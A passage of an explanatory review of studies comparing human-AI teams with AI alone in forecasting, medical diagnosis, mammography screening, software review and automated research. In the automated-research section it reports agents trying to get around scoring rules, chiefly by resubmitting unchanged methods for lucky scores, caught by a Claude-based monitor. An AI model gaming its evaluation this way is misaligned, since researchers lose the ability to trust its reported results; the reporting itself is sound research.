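With σ_A = 0.30 and σ_H = 0.40, the right-hand side is (0.27 − 0.16) / 0.24, or about 0.46. If the correlation between the errors is higher than that, giving the person's forecasts equal weight makes the combined forecasts worse than the AI's alone.

Giving the person less weight helps in more cases. If the person's forecast has weight w and the AI's has 1 − w, the expected squared error is

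(1 − w)²σ_A² + w²σ_H² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ_Aσ_H.

When w is very small, increasing it slightly reduces the error as long as ρσ_H < σ_A. In this example, ρ has to be below 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. The best weight for the person is then

w = (σ_A² − ρσ_Aσ_H) / (σ_A² + σ_H² − 2ρσ_Aσ_H).

The AI's expected squared error alone is 0.090. The combined forecasts compare as follows:

| Error correlation | Equal average | Best weight for the person | Best weighted average |
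|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.063 | 36% | 0.058 |
| 0.3 | 0.081 | 30% | 0.074 |
| 0.6 | 0.099 | 17% | 0.087 |
| 0.75 | 0.108 | 0% | 0.090 |

At a correlation of 0.6, the person can still help slightly, but only if given a small weight. Someone who doesn't know the correlation could easily give the person too much weight.

If an AI and a person are equally accurate, an equally weighted average of their forecasts helps whenever their errors have a correlation below 1. Superforecasters and the best AI systems may now be about equally accurate. But the gain is only 5% at a correlation of 0.9, and another AI might provide the same benefit. Some developers already add a model from a different company because it tends to make different errors. A human forecaster would have to add more than a second AI does, or at least enough to justify the cost. A forecast from a group of superforecasters can cost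 more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch's system takes about ten minutes and costs a few dollars.

### When the AI's accuracy is uncertain

The formula for the best weight assumes that we know how accurate both partners are. Byun and Wilder study cases where we don't. In their main model, a person knows how their own estimates relate to the truth and how they vary with the AI's, but not how well the AI's estimates track the truth. For example, a scientist can easily ask an AI to predict the results of a hundred experiments, but has to run them to check the predictions.

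The person starts with their own estimate and takes out the part of the AI's estimate that they could have predicted from it. What remains is the AI's new contribution, r. The combined forecast is

person's estimate + b × r,

where b is a cautious weight. Some positive value of b will improve on the person's estimate under every possibility they consider plausible if and only if

γ < δ × N.

Here δ is the lowest plausible covariance between the AI's estimates and the truth, and γ is the highest plausible covariance between the two partners' errors. N is the share of the variation in the person's estimates that is unrelated to the truth.

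If δ = 0.3, γ has to be below 0.15 when half of the variation in the person's estimates is noise, and below 0.06 when the person is more accurate and only a fifth is noise. The more accurate the person is, the harder it is to be sure that the AI will help. In a simulation with an error correlation of 0.8, the combination beat the person only when the person's estimates were noisier than the AI's. A similar condition guarantees that the AI will not worsen yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to invest in an experiment.

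The same mathematics applies if we know an AI's record but not how well a particular person forecasts. N is then the share of noise in the AI's estimates. As the AI improves, we need stronger evidence about the person before we can be sure adding them will help.

Byun and Wilder tested GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini on two sets of questions. One came from ForecastBench, with 7,383 human forecasts. The other asked for the results of 43 social science survey experiments run between 2016 and 2022. They also tried several prompts meant to make the AI's errors less like people's, including one that asked for contrarian reasoning:

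| Questions and prompt | Error correlation | AI's mean squared error | Person's, after rescaling | Combination's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, ordinary | 0.963 | 0.451 | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| ForecastBench, contrarian | 0.498 | 0.216 | 0.154 | 0.153 |
| Survey experiments, ordinary | 0.216 | 0.0285 | 0.00524 | 0.00510 |
| Survey experiments, contrarian | −0.338 | 0.0351 | 0.00524 | 0.00490 |

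With ordinary prompts, the errors were positively correlated on both sets, so the models did not meet the condition under which improvement is easiest to guarantee. Of the 12 combinations of prompts and tasks, only the contrarian prompt on the survey experiments made the correlation negative. That prompt made the AI less accurate by itself but more useful to the person, reducing the person's error by about 6%. Developers who choose a model only for its own accuracy could therefore miss the one that would help people most.

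The ForecastBench figures need some caution. Before rescaling, the human forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.514, which is far worse than the scores on ForecastBench's own leaderboard and about twice the 0.25 that would come from answering 50% to every yes-or-no question. Byun and Wilder rescaled the human forecasts to fit the outcomes but report the AI's error without the same correction, so the table cannot show whether the combination would beat a well-calibrated AI.

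Some correlation between forecasters' errors is also unavoidable. If two forecasters both give an event a 10% chance and it happens, both are wrong by 0.9, even if they worked independently. Suppose such surprises add 0.15 to the expected squared error of both an AI and a person, and independent mistakes add another 0.01 for the AI and 0.02 for the person. The correlation between their total errors is then about 0.91. Averaging their forecasts still reduces the expected squared error from the AI's 0.160 to 0.1575, because the independent mistakes partly cancel. A high correlation alone therefore does not prove that a person has nothing to add.

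### Questions where people may still have an edge

The questions in the contests described here are mostly about events in the next few months. A forecaster at the company Mantic believes that human judgement still has an edge in forecasts several years ahead, though AI forecasters have not existed for long enough to test this properly. People can also collect information that nobody has put online.

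AI may be weaker on conditional questions too, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems did significantly worse on these in a test about a year earlier. Experts at the institute thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on them, but were working on a benchmark to measure this better.

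Other weaknesses may not last. Telling the Future, written by a forecaster who works with Preseen, says AI systems sometimes cannot read web pages that people can, and sometimes miss connections that other forecasters make. But Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic and followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel. It works fast enough to do research where a person would have to rely on judgement, and the forecaster now thinks such judgement matters less than he used to believe.

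## Medical diagnosis

A doctor who has talked to, examined or previously treated a patient can know things about them that a machine does not. In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl explained why such knowledge should help and why it often doesn't.

### Meehl's broken leg

Meehl compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas, such as which prisoners would break parole and which patients would recover. In about twenty studies, the formulas nearly always did at least as well as the clinicians.

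He still thought a person could sometimes improve on a formula. Suppose a formula predicts that a professor will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight. Someone who knows that the professor has just broken his leg should ignore the formula.

The broken leg is an unusually good reason to override the formula because it is a plain fact, it will almost certainly keep him at home, and the formula did not include it. In a 1989 review, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians who were free to override a formula saw too many exceptions. Clinicians often don't find out how their predictions turned out, so they have little chance to learn which exceptions were real.

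Bad overrides can cancel the benefit of good ones. Suppose a formula gets 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases right. A clinician knows a decisive fact in 20 of the 100 cases it gets wrong and corrects them all, but also overrides the formula in 80 other cases on a hunch. At least 30 of those hunches have to be right for the clinician to match the formula. If only 20 are right, the clinician gets 880 cases right.

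### GPT-4 and fifty physicians

Language models let researchers test the same question with a much more capable partner. For *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues randomly assigned 50 US physicians in late 2023 to work with or without GPT-4. Both groups could use their usual resources, such as Google and medical reference sites. Each physician had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. The cases had never been public, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers in training.

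For each case, physicians listed three possible diagnoses and the findings for and against each one. They then chose the most likely diagnosis and suggested up to three next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing which group they came from. The researchers also gave GPT-4 each case three times, using a prompt they had refined beforehand:

| Who answered | Median score | Middle half of scores |
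|---|---|---|
| Physicians with usual resources | 74% | 63–84% |
| Physicians with usual resources and GPT-4 | 76% | 66–87% |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% | 82–97% |

The estimated benefit of access to GPT-4 was 2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −4 to 8. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that this is consistent with a modest improvement, but there was no sign of synergy. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, though with only six cases the interval was wide, from 2 to 30 points.

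Only about a tenth of the marks were for the final diagnosis, and more than half were for listing findings for and against the three candidate diagnoses. A chatbot can write such lists quickly and thoroughly, while a physician with an hour for several cases may leave out something they know. GPT-4's lead in naming the right disease may therefore have been smaller than its lead in total marks.

Goh and colleagues suggested that the physicians might have done better with training in how to prompt the model. Many had little experience with it, and they could use it however they chose. Physicians who used such models more than once a month gained about 5 points from access, while the others gained nothing, but the groups were too small to show whether the difference was real. Physicians may also have held on to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them. As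 *Augmentation or erosion?* notes, the trial did not test any of these explanations.

### Later trials

*From Tool to Teammate*, a 2025 trial, addressed the prompting explanation by using a custom version of GPT-4 with standing instructions to collaborate on diagnosis, so that success depended less on each doctor's skill at prompting. The trial used the same kind of structured questions as Goh and colleagues. For a design like this to produce synergy, it has to raise doctors' scores from the mid-70s to above the 92% that GPT-4 had already reached without them.

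The task may matter as well. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* tested 92 physicians on open-ended questions about how to manage a patient's care, which often have no single right answer. Those with GPT-4 scored about six percentage points higher than those with conventional resources alone. GPT-4 may have helped about equally with diagnosis, since the interval in the diagnosis trial included a gain of six points.

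These trials used GPT-4, which is far behind today's models, so its 92% is now a historical result.

Margondai and colleagues describe a 2025 test of a Microsoft system that coordinates several steps of AI reasoning. The system correctly diagnosed 80–85.5% of 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while 21 physicians averaged 20%. The physicians were generalists facing unusually difficult cases, and the researchers did not let them use search engines or consult colleagues. The test therefore provides little evidence of how much better the system is than a doctor in ordinary practice, and no evidence of whether a doctor would have improved the system's answers.

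### What written cases leave out

By the time a case is on paper, a clinician has already done much of the diagnostic work by questioning the patient, noticing what was unusual and deciding which details to record. In their written cases, Goh and colleagues replaced technical terms that would have given away the answer with ordinary descriptions. "Livedo reticularis", for example, became a purple, red, lacy rash. This made the case harder, but GPT-4 still did not have to notice the rash or decide that it mattered.

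Using written cases probably favours the AI. A doctor can ask another question when an answer seems odd, or see that a patient is in more pain than they admit, and written cases don't test either skill. But they also spare doctors some difficulties of ordinary work. The physicians without GPT-4 typically spent more than nine minutes on each case, and they did not have other patients waiting. An AI might also take a good history itself. Goh and colleagues mention early studies suggesting that language models can do this, but say more research is needed.

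If doctors are better at collecting the facts and AI is better at interpreting them, a team could do well by dividing the work. Here is an example with made-up numbers:

| Who takes the history | Who makes the diagnosis | Chance of learning the key fact | Correct with the key fact | Correct without it | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Doctor | 95% | 80% | 50% | 78.5% |
| AI | AI | 70% | 90% | 60% | 81% |
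| Doctor | AI | 95% | 90% | 60% | 88.5% |

The AI does better than the doctor overall, but the best result comes when the doctor takes the history and the AI makes the diagnosis. A trial with ready-made cases cannot detect this advantage because everyone gets the same facts, which leaves the doctor to improve only the part of the work at which the AI may already be better. A fairer test would compare doctors, AI and teams from the first conversation with the patient.

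Examining a patient is harder to hand over to a language model. The model can interpret a description of a swollen abdomen, but someone has to press on the abdomen. For now, people therefore have a part in many diagnoses, whether or not they are better than the model at reasoning from the results.

A patient may want a doctor who can explain a decision and answer for a mistake, and the law may require one. These are reasons to involve a doctor even if the AI alone is more accurate, but they do not make the team's diagnoses more accurate.

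A short trial also cannot show how using AI for years affects doctors' own skills. Margondai and colleagues discuss a study of 19 experienced endoscopists who began using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. After the change, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 22.4% of colonoscopies done without AI, down from 28.4% before. They might have come to depend on the AI, but the evidence that they lost skill is weak. The patients before and after the change differed in ways that affect detection, and the number of adenomas found per colonoscopy did not fall significantly.

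### Why better advice did not help radiologists

Radiology allows a closer test of Meehl's broken-leg case, because researchers can control what information the doctor and the machine each have. For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first released in 2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues asked 227 radiologists to judge chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The researchers varied whether a radiologist also saw the patient's clinical history, an AI's predictions, both or neither.

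The AI was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and was given only the image. The patient's history, which included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, can matter a great deal. For example, a cloudy area on an X-ray may be pus from pneumonia, but if the patient has no cough, cancer becomes more likely.

Agarwal and colleagues compared each judgement with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists, because many of these conditions have no definitive test. One standard measure of accuracy is the chance of giving a higher probability to a random patient with a condition than to a random patient without it. On this measure, the AI scored 0.85 and was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The best statistical combination of its predictions with the radiologists' own judgements scored 0.88, so there was some room for the two together to beat the AI alone.

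Seeing the clinical history, which the AI lacked, brought radiologists' estimates 4% closer to the specialists' view. Seeing the AI's predictions moved their estimates about 18% closer to the AI's but did not improve them on average.

The average combined gains and losses that roughly cancelled out. The AI's predictions made radiologists more accurate when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and less accurate when it was uncertain. The predictions also helped radiologists who were unsure, but reduced the accuracy of those who were already confident that a condition was absent.

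Agarwal and colleagues explain this with two errors. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own judgement. They also treated it as independent evidence, although both had drawn conclusions from the same X-ray. In simplified form, the model is

log(combined odds) = b × log(change in odds implied by the AI) + d × log(radiologist's own odds).

If the radiologists had combined the evidence correctly, b and d would both have been 1, and the AI's term would have counted only what the AI added to their own knowledge. Instead, they behaved as if b were about 0.26 and d about 0.88, and they made no allowance for overlap between the AI's information and their own.

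Suppose 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the chance at 30%. The AI also estimates 30%, based on the same shadow, so its prediction adds no information and the radiologist should stay at 30%. Treating the prediction as independent evidence and giving it full weight would raise the estimate to 62%. Giving it a weight of 0.26, and leaving the radiologist's own weight at 1 for simplicity, raises the estimate to 38%. This is still less accurate than ignoring the prediction, but underweighting it has reduced the error.

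Now suppose the AI gives this patient only a 1% chance of having the condition, based on a detail the radiologist missed. If that evidence is independent, the estimate should fall from 30% to about 4%. With a weight of 0.26, it falls only to 19%.

Radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that a condition was absent. Agarwal and colleagues therefore rejected a possibly simpler explanation, that fear of missing a disease makes radiologists willing to raise their estimates after seeing the AI's prediction but reluctant to lower them.

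Agarwal and colleagues then used their data to work out who should decide each case. Radiologists did better than the AI when it was uncertain. When it was confident that a condition was absent, the AI alone did better than radiologists who had seen its prediction. For one of the conditions, the best policy was to give about half the cases to the AI alone, even when a missed diagnosis was extremely harmful. Most of the rest went to radiologists who had not seen the AI's prediction.

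This is a calculation from the experiment, not a trial of the policy. The AI was an older academic system, and the radiologists had only brief training with it. With more practice, they might learn to combine the evidence better, since 48% of them already improved with the AI's help.

### Breast screening in the MASAI trial

In Sweden, a different way of combining radiologists with AI has worked well in practice. Two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. In the MASAI trial, AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one read the rest. The AI also helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas.

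Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, report the final results for nearly 106,000 women. The table adds the number of cancers found at screening, from the 2026 position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*:

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
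|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are those diagnosed between a clear screening and the next one due, or within two years of a woman's last screening. The 12% reduction could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). But the trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it narrowly did, since the upper end of the 95% confidence interval was an 18% increase. Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do.

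The higher sensitivity is harder to interpret because some of the additional cancers might have grown too slowly to ever harm the women. Finding 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 would have raised sensitivity from about 74% to 78% even if the number of interval cancers had stayed the same. According to the position paper, the additional cancers suggest a real benefit because most were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Some of them could still have been harmless.

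MASAI may have succeeded partly because AI and radiologists miss different cancers. In a 2026 Norwegian study, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, AI gave its highest risk score to about 45% of the mammograms from women who later had an interval cancer, which radiologists had not caught at screening. But most women with the highest score do not have cancer, so someone still has to decide whom to call back.

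The workflow also depends less on radiologists knowing how much to trust the AI in each case, because the AI's score determined how much human attention each mammogram received. Radiologists still saw the AI's marks and could misjudge them.

### Whether AI has read mammograms alone

MASAI shows that radiologists with AI can do at least as well as two radiologists without it. Because at least one radiologist read every mammogram, the trial had no AI-alone group and cannot show that radiologists with AI do better than AI alone.

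An earlier Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, tested both AI alone and AI with one radiologist. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, reported in 2023 that each performed about as well as two radiologists. This gives no clear sign that adding a radiologist improved on AI alone, but it does not prove that the two were equally good.

"AI alone" also had a limited meaning in that study. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, AI read the mammograms separately from two radiologists, who could not see its results. If its risk score was high enough, the case went to a consensus conference even if neither radiologist had flagged it. People at the conference could therefore reject the AI's false alarms before a woman was called back.

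A Spanish trial of 31,301 women went further by letting AI clear some mammograms without a radiologist. According to France's Institut national du cancer, the researchers applied two methods to the same women. One was ordinary double reading. In the other, AI classified low-risk mammograms as normal, and radiologists read the rest twice with its help. The AI method found more breast cancers, as AuntMinnie reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, and it cut workload by about 64%.

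This is close to the division of labour that Agarwal and colleagues recommended, except that radiologists used AI on the cases they kept. Radiologists had also read the low-risk mammograms as usual, so the researchers could check what the AI missed. In routine use, nobody would look at those mammograms, and a missed cancer might not be found until the woman had symptoms or her next screening.

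## Software and scientific research

A radiologist reading a mammogram already knows what to look for, but people working in software and science often have to choose the problem, solve it, and judge whether the result is any good. This seems to leave more room for people to contribute, even though AI agents (language models that work through many steps using tools such as a web browser) can now do much of the rest. It also makes the human contribution harder to measure, because there is often no known correct answer to compare the result with.

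### Whether AI speeds up experienced programmers

In early 2025, the non-profit METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. They submitted 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Fortune reports that the developers expected AI to save time. Tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

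METR (2026) describes a second trial, which began that August with newer tools. Ten returning developers took 18% less time with AI and 47 new ones took 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because 30–50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. For example, if AI halves the time for two of a developer's ten equally long tasks and doesn't help with the rest, it saves 10% of the total time. If the developer withholds those two tasks, the trial would show no saving.

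The first trial shows that AI assistance can slow experts down, though it may no longer slow the same developers. Neither trial tested AI alone, so they could test only whether people do better with AI than without it (augmentation), not whether people and AI together outperform either alone (synergy).

People's estimates of how much AI helps them are a poor substitute for trials. In METR's May 2026 survey, respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, around the time of the first trial, which measured a slowdown. The survey measured perceived value, not time, so both results could be right. But METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how unreliable such estimates had been.

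### When reviewers cannot keep up

Programmers usually submit a change to shared code as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before it joins the main code. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a target of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer with AI. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 of its developers and 196,212 pull requests:

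| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Output per developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level, but AI may not have caused all of that. The main estimate by He and colleagues is a rise to 1.46 times the earlier level. It compares developers' output before and after they adopted AI, and adjusts for changes that affected everyone in the same month. The number of pull requests is also an imperfect measure of useful work, although developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

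Across the company, the number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers rose to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. These figures imply that the number of pull requests with written human comments rose by about two thirds (3.1 × 21/39 ≈ 1.67), or about a tenth per reviewer, even though a much smaller share of all pull requests received such comments.

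The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise. Human review may have been catching few serious problems, the AI reviewers may have caught them instead, or the problems may not have surfaced yet. He and colleagues warn that their measures miss many defects. The company also did not choose at random which changes would skip human review, so its record cannot show how well AI alone would have done.

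*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes a dispute over the human role in code review. Some people see human review as the bottleneck that keeps AI from delivering its promised gains, and the company StrongDM instructs its agents that code "must not be reviewed by humans." Others want people to stay accountable at every step.

A single rule for all code is probably a mistake. A human review saves time on average if

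p × c × L > R,

where p is the chance that a change contains a serious defect, c is the chance that the reviewer catches a defect that automated checks would miss, L is the number of hours the defect would cost and R is the number of hours the review takes. If p is 2% and c is 50%, a half-hour review is worthwhile only when a defect would cost more than 50 hours. That may be true of payment software but not of an internal dashboard. If overworked reviewers catch only 10% of such defects, the threshold rises to 250 hours. Giving reviewers more code can therefore make each review less worthwhile, even if the code is no better than before.

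### Research with a score to improve

Agents are particularly good at research when a computer can score each attempt. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents look for ways to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, such as deceiving users or agreeing with their mistakes. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on one behaviour at a time. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about 30 minutes and received a score. The agents shared their results and repeated this process for up to 48 hours.

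On each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before).

If training raised a model's honesty score from 40% to 85%, for example, the method closed 75% of the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these results over three to five tests, so a method that made no improvement on just one test got zero overall. The researchers also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

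For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They covered seven of the ten behaviours. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human proposal, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead.

The researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents made about 150 scored attempts, so Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. Choosing the best of many attempts also favors lucky scores. If 150 equally good methods had random scoring errors with a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest score would typically be about 13 points too high. Luck does not explain the whole improvement, because the agents' top methods also beat the untrained models on tests the agents had never seen.

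Anthropic, where some of the work took place, says in its summary that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while human researchers closed 20%. But the human figure is the average of six proposals, and the agents' figure is an average of the best methods from several runs. Anthropic also says there that the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal.

Another part of the experiment is closer to a test of human-AI teams against AI alone. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well, so the human ideas produced no detectable benefit. The comparison tested only one kind of human contribution, an idea given at the start, which the agents could later abandon. People had also chosen the behaviours, the tests and the rules for both groups. Chen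 and colleagues suggest that people should choose or build the tests, let agents search for methods, and then refine the best ones, but they did not test whether human refinement would improve the results.

The rules mattered because agents sometimes tried to get around them. A monitoring system found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a better score by chance. The monitor was a Claude model, so people did not do most of the checking either.

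Anthropic had published a similar result earlier. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported that agents outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model with a weaker one as its supervisor. In both studies, Anthropic was reporting on its own models.

Mathematics problems with known answers also allow automatic scoring. Google's AI co-mathematician scored 48% in May 2026 on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very difficult problems from Epoch AI, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September. These scores are not strictly comparable, because in June Epoch AI replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43. The revision addressed errors in 42% of problems across all FrontierMath tiers. If 30% of the original Tier 4 answers had been wrong, even a perfect mathematician would have scored only about 70% on the old set. Some of the apparent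 progress may therefore come from the corrections. For both versions, people had already chosen the problems and worked out the answers.

### Research without a score

Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse when it had to decide for itself what would count as a good result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect changes in a model's input data that could make the model unreliable. For each question, an agent had six days and $3,000 to run the model, plus computing credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

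One paper scored 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing faults in their computing environment. This surprised the researchers' colleagues, since 9 of the 11 surveyed beforehand had expected errors that the agents could not resolve. Even the agents' first ideas resembled those of the original authors.

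The agents' main weakness was judgement. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. The other agent considered six approaches and, within 14 hours, rejected them all based on small tests. It then wrote a paper arguing that the kind of detector it was looking for could not work, although it had about 110 hours left before its original deadline.

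AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human experts later criticised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and never started again with a new approach. A person might have helped a great deal just by telling them to start again, but the experiment did not test this because it included no human-AI teams.

The evidence is limited to two papers. The graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence, which could have influenced the study's design. The team repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and found similar problems. That agent found more realistic data, but it used up its $3,000 in just over two days, leaving little for writing the paper.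 Newer models may do better.

Opus 4.8 was the main model in both this study and Chen and colleagues', so a difference between models cannot explain the contrasting results. Having a score probably mattered a lot, because the agents could use it to see when a method had failed and whether a new one was better. But the human work used for comparison also differed. Chen and colleagues' human researchers had up to eight hours and no chance to revise, while the researchers in the other study had spent months on their papers.

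King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, thinks human scientists are still better than AI at finding questions that are "important rather than merely tractable." This expert opinion would be hard to test, since scientists can disagree for years about which questions were important.

Human judgement is not always a reliable check either. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated AI safety research could contain systematic errors that both people and agents miss. In that case, adding a human reviewer would increase confidence in the result without making it more accurate. Such correlated errors are a worse problem in open-ended research because there may be no later answer that reveals the mistake.

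### How often agents need help

Counting how often people intervene is another way to estimate what they contribute. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company has reached its goal of building an automated research intern. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Yet over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

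This suggests that agents still need considerable help, but it does not show how many tasks would have failed without it. Suppose people intervened in 60 of 100 successful tasks. If 45 of those would have succeeded anyway, only 15 needed the help. Researchers might also have intervened because they changed their minds about what they wanted. OpenAI used an AI system to classify the outcomes and left out tasks whose outcome was unclear.

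OpenAI says people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to release a model. High-level planning makes up a minimal share of what its agents write. That could mean agents are bad at planning, or that researchers prefer to do it themselves.

Anthropic's figures suggest that people are handing more of the work to AI. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce these ratings. Both companies are describing their own products, and outsiders cannot easily check their figures.

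Even accurate figures of this kind would show only how companies divide the work, which depends on habit, trust and security rules as well as ability. To find out what human help adds, a company could withhold it from a random sample of tasks, then have experts grade all the results without knowing which tasks had help.

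## What the pooled experiments say about human-AI teams

Whether a human-AI team beats AI alone depends on the task, the people and the AI, so one experiment can't show whether teams usually do. Researchers therefore pool many experiments in a meta-analysis to estimate the average effect and look for conditions that raise or lower it.

The experiments measure performance in different units, such as percentage correct or minutes taken. Researchers put the results on one scale using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. If people average 70 points alone and 75 with an AI, and the standard deviation is 10, g is about 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

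### The 2024 meta-analysis

Vaccaro and colleagues looked for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They found 106, reported in 74 papers, and calculated 370 effect sizes. A positive number means that the team did better:

| Team compared with | All 370 effects | AI stronger alone (249) | Person stronger alone (121) |
|---|---|---|---|
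| Person alone | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| Better of the two | −0.23 | −0.54 | 0.46 |
| AI alone | 0.30 | −0.53 | 2.20 |

For experiments where the AI was stronger, "AI alone" and "better of the two" are the same comparison. Their figures differ slightly because the researchers fitted a separate model for each row.

On average, human-AI teams clearly beat people working alone, which is called augmentation. But they did worse on average than the better of the human or the AI alone (95% interval −0.39 to −0.07), so they did not show synergy.

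The bottom row is the most direct test of the claim that teams beat AI alone. The average of 0.30 favors teams, but the interval runs from −0.03 to 0.62, which includes zero. The positive average comes from experiments in which the AI was the weaker partner. Where the AI was stronger, adding a person lowered performance by about half a standard deviation. The claim is therefore harder to defend for tasks where AI has overtaken people.

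The effects also varied widely around the averages, so synergy was fairly common but not reliable. The estimated variance of the true effects on synergy was 1.19, a standard deviation of about 1.1. If those effects follow a normal distribution, about 42% are above zero. The raw results are similar, with 140 of 315 effects positive in decision tasks scored by accuracy.

The figure for augmentation may be too high. Smaller experiments tended to report larger gains over people working alone, which can happen when researchers publish mainly their successes. Vaccaro and colleagues found no such pattern for synergy.

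### Decisions and creative work

In most of the experiments, people chose among options or estimated a number. Average synergy in these decision tasks was −0.27. In creation tasks, where people produced something open-ended such as a text or an image, it was 0.19. The difference was statistically significant, but the creation average had an interval from −0.09 to 0.48 and came from only 34 effects.

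Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work mixes parts that need human insight with routine parts that AI can do at least as well as people. For example, a person might decide what a picture should show and leave the details to an image generator.

Another possible explanation is that the AI systems were worse at creative work. In creation tasks, teams beat the AI by 1.07 but people by only 0.52, which suggests that people were usually the stronger partner. In decision tasks, teams beat the AI by 0.22 and people by 0.65, which suggests that the AI was usually stronger. The difference between task types may therefore partly reflect which partner was stronger. If so, the teams' advantage in creative work may have shrunk since 2023, because language models have become much better at writing.

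### The automated update

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeats the 2024 analysis for generative AI, systems that produce text, images or other content. AI agents search for papers, decide which ones qualify, extract the numbers and add new studies as journals publish them. The release of 26 October 2026 includes 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the 2024 analysis.

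People with generative AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53, interval 0.45 to 0.61). Only 54 experiments, which contributed 171 of the effects, also measured the AI alone. In those, teams did worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). Leaving out eight experiments with outlying results moved the average to −0.20, still clearly below zero.

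In the 2024 analysis, average synergy rose from −0.56 for papers published in 2020 to 0.11 for those from the first half of 2023, which gave some reason to expect further improvement. The newer experiments do not continue that trend, but they don't show that teams have got worse either, because the intervals of the two analyses overlap.

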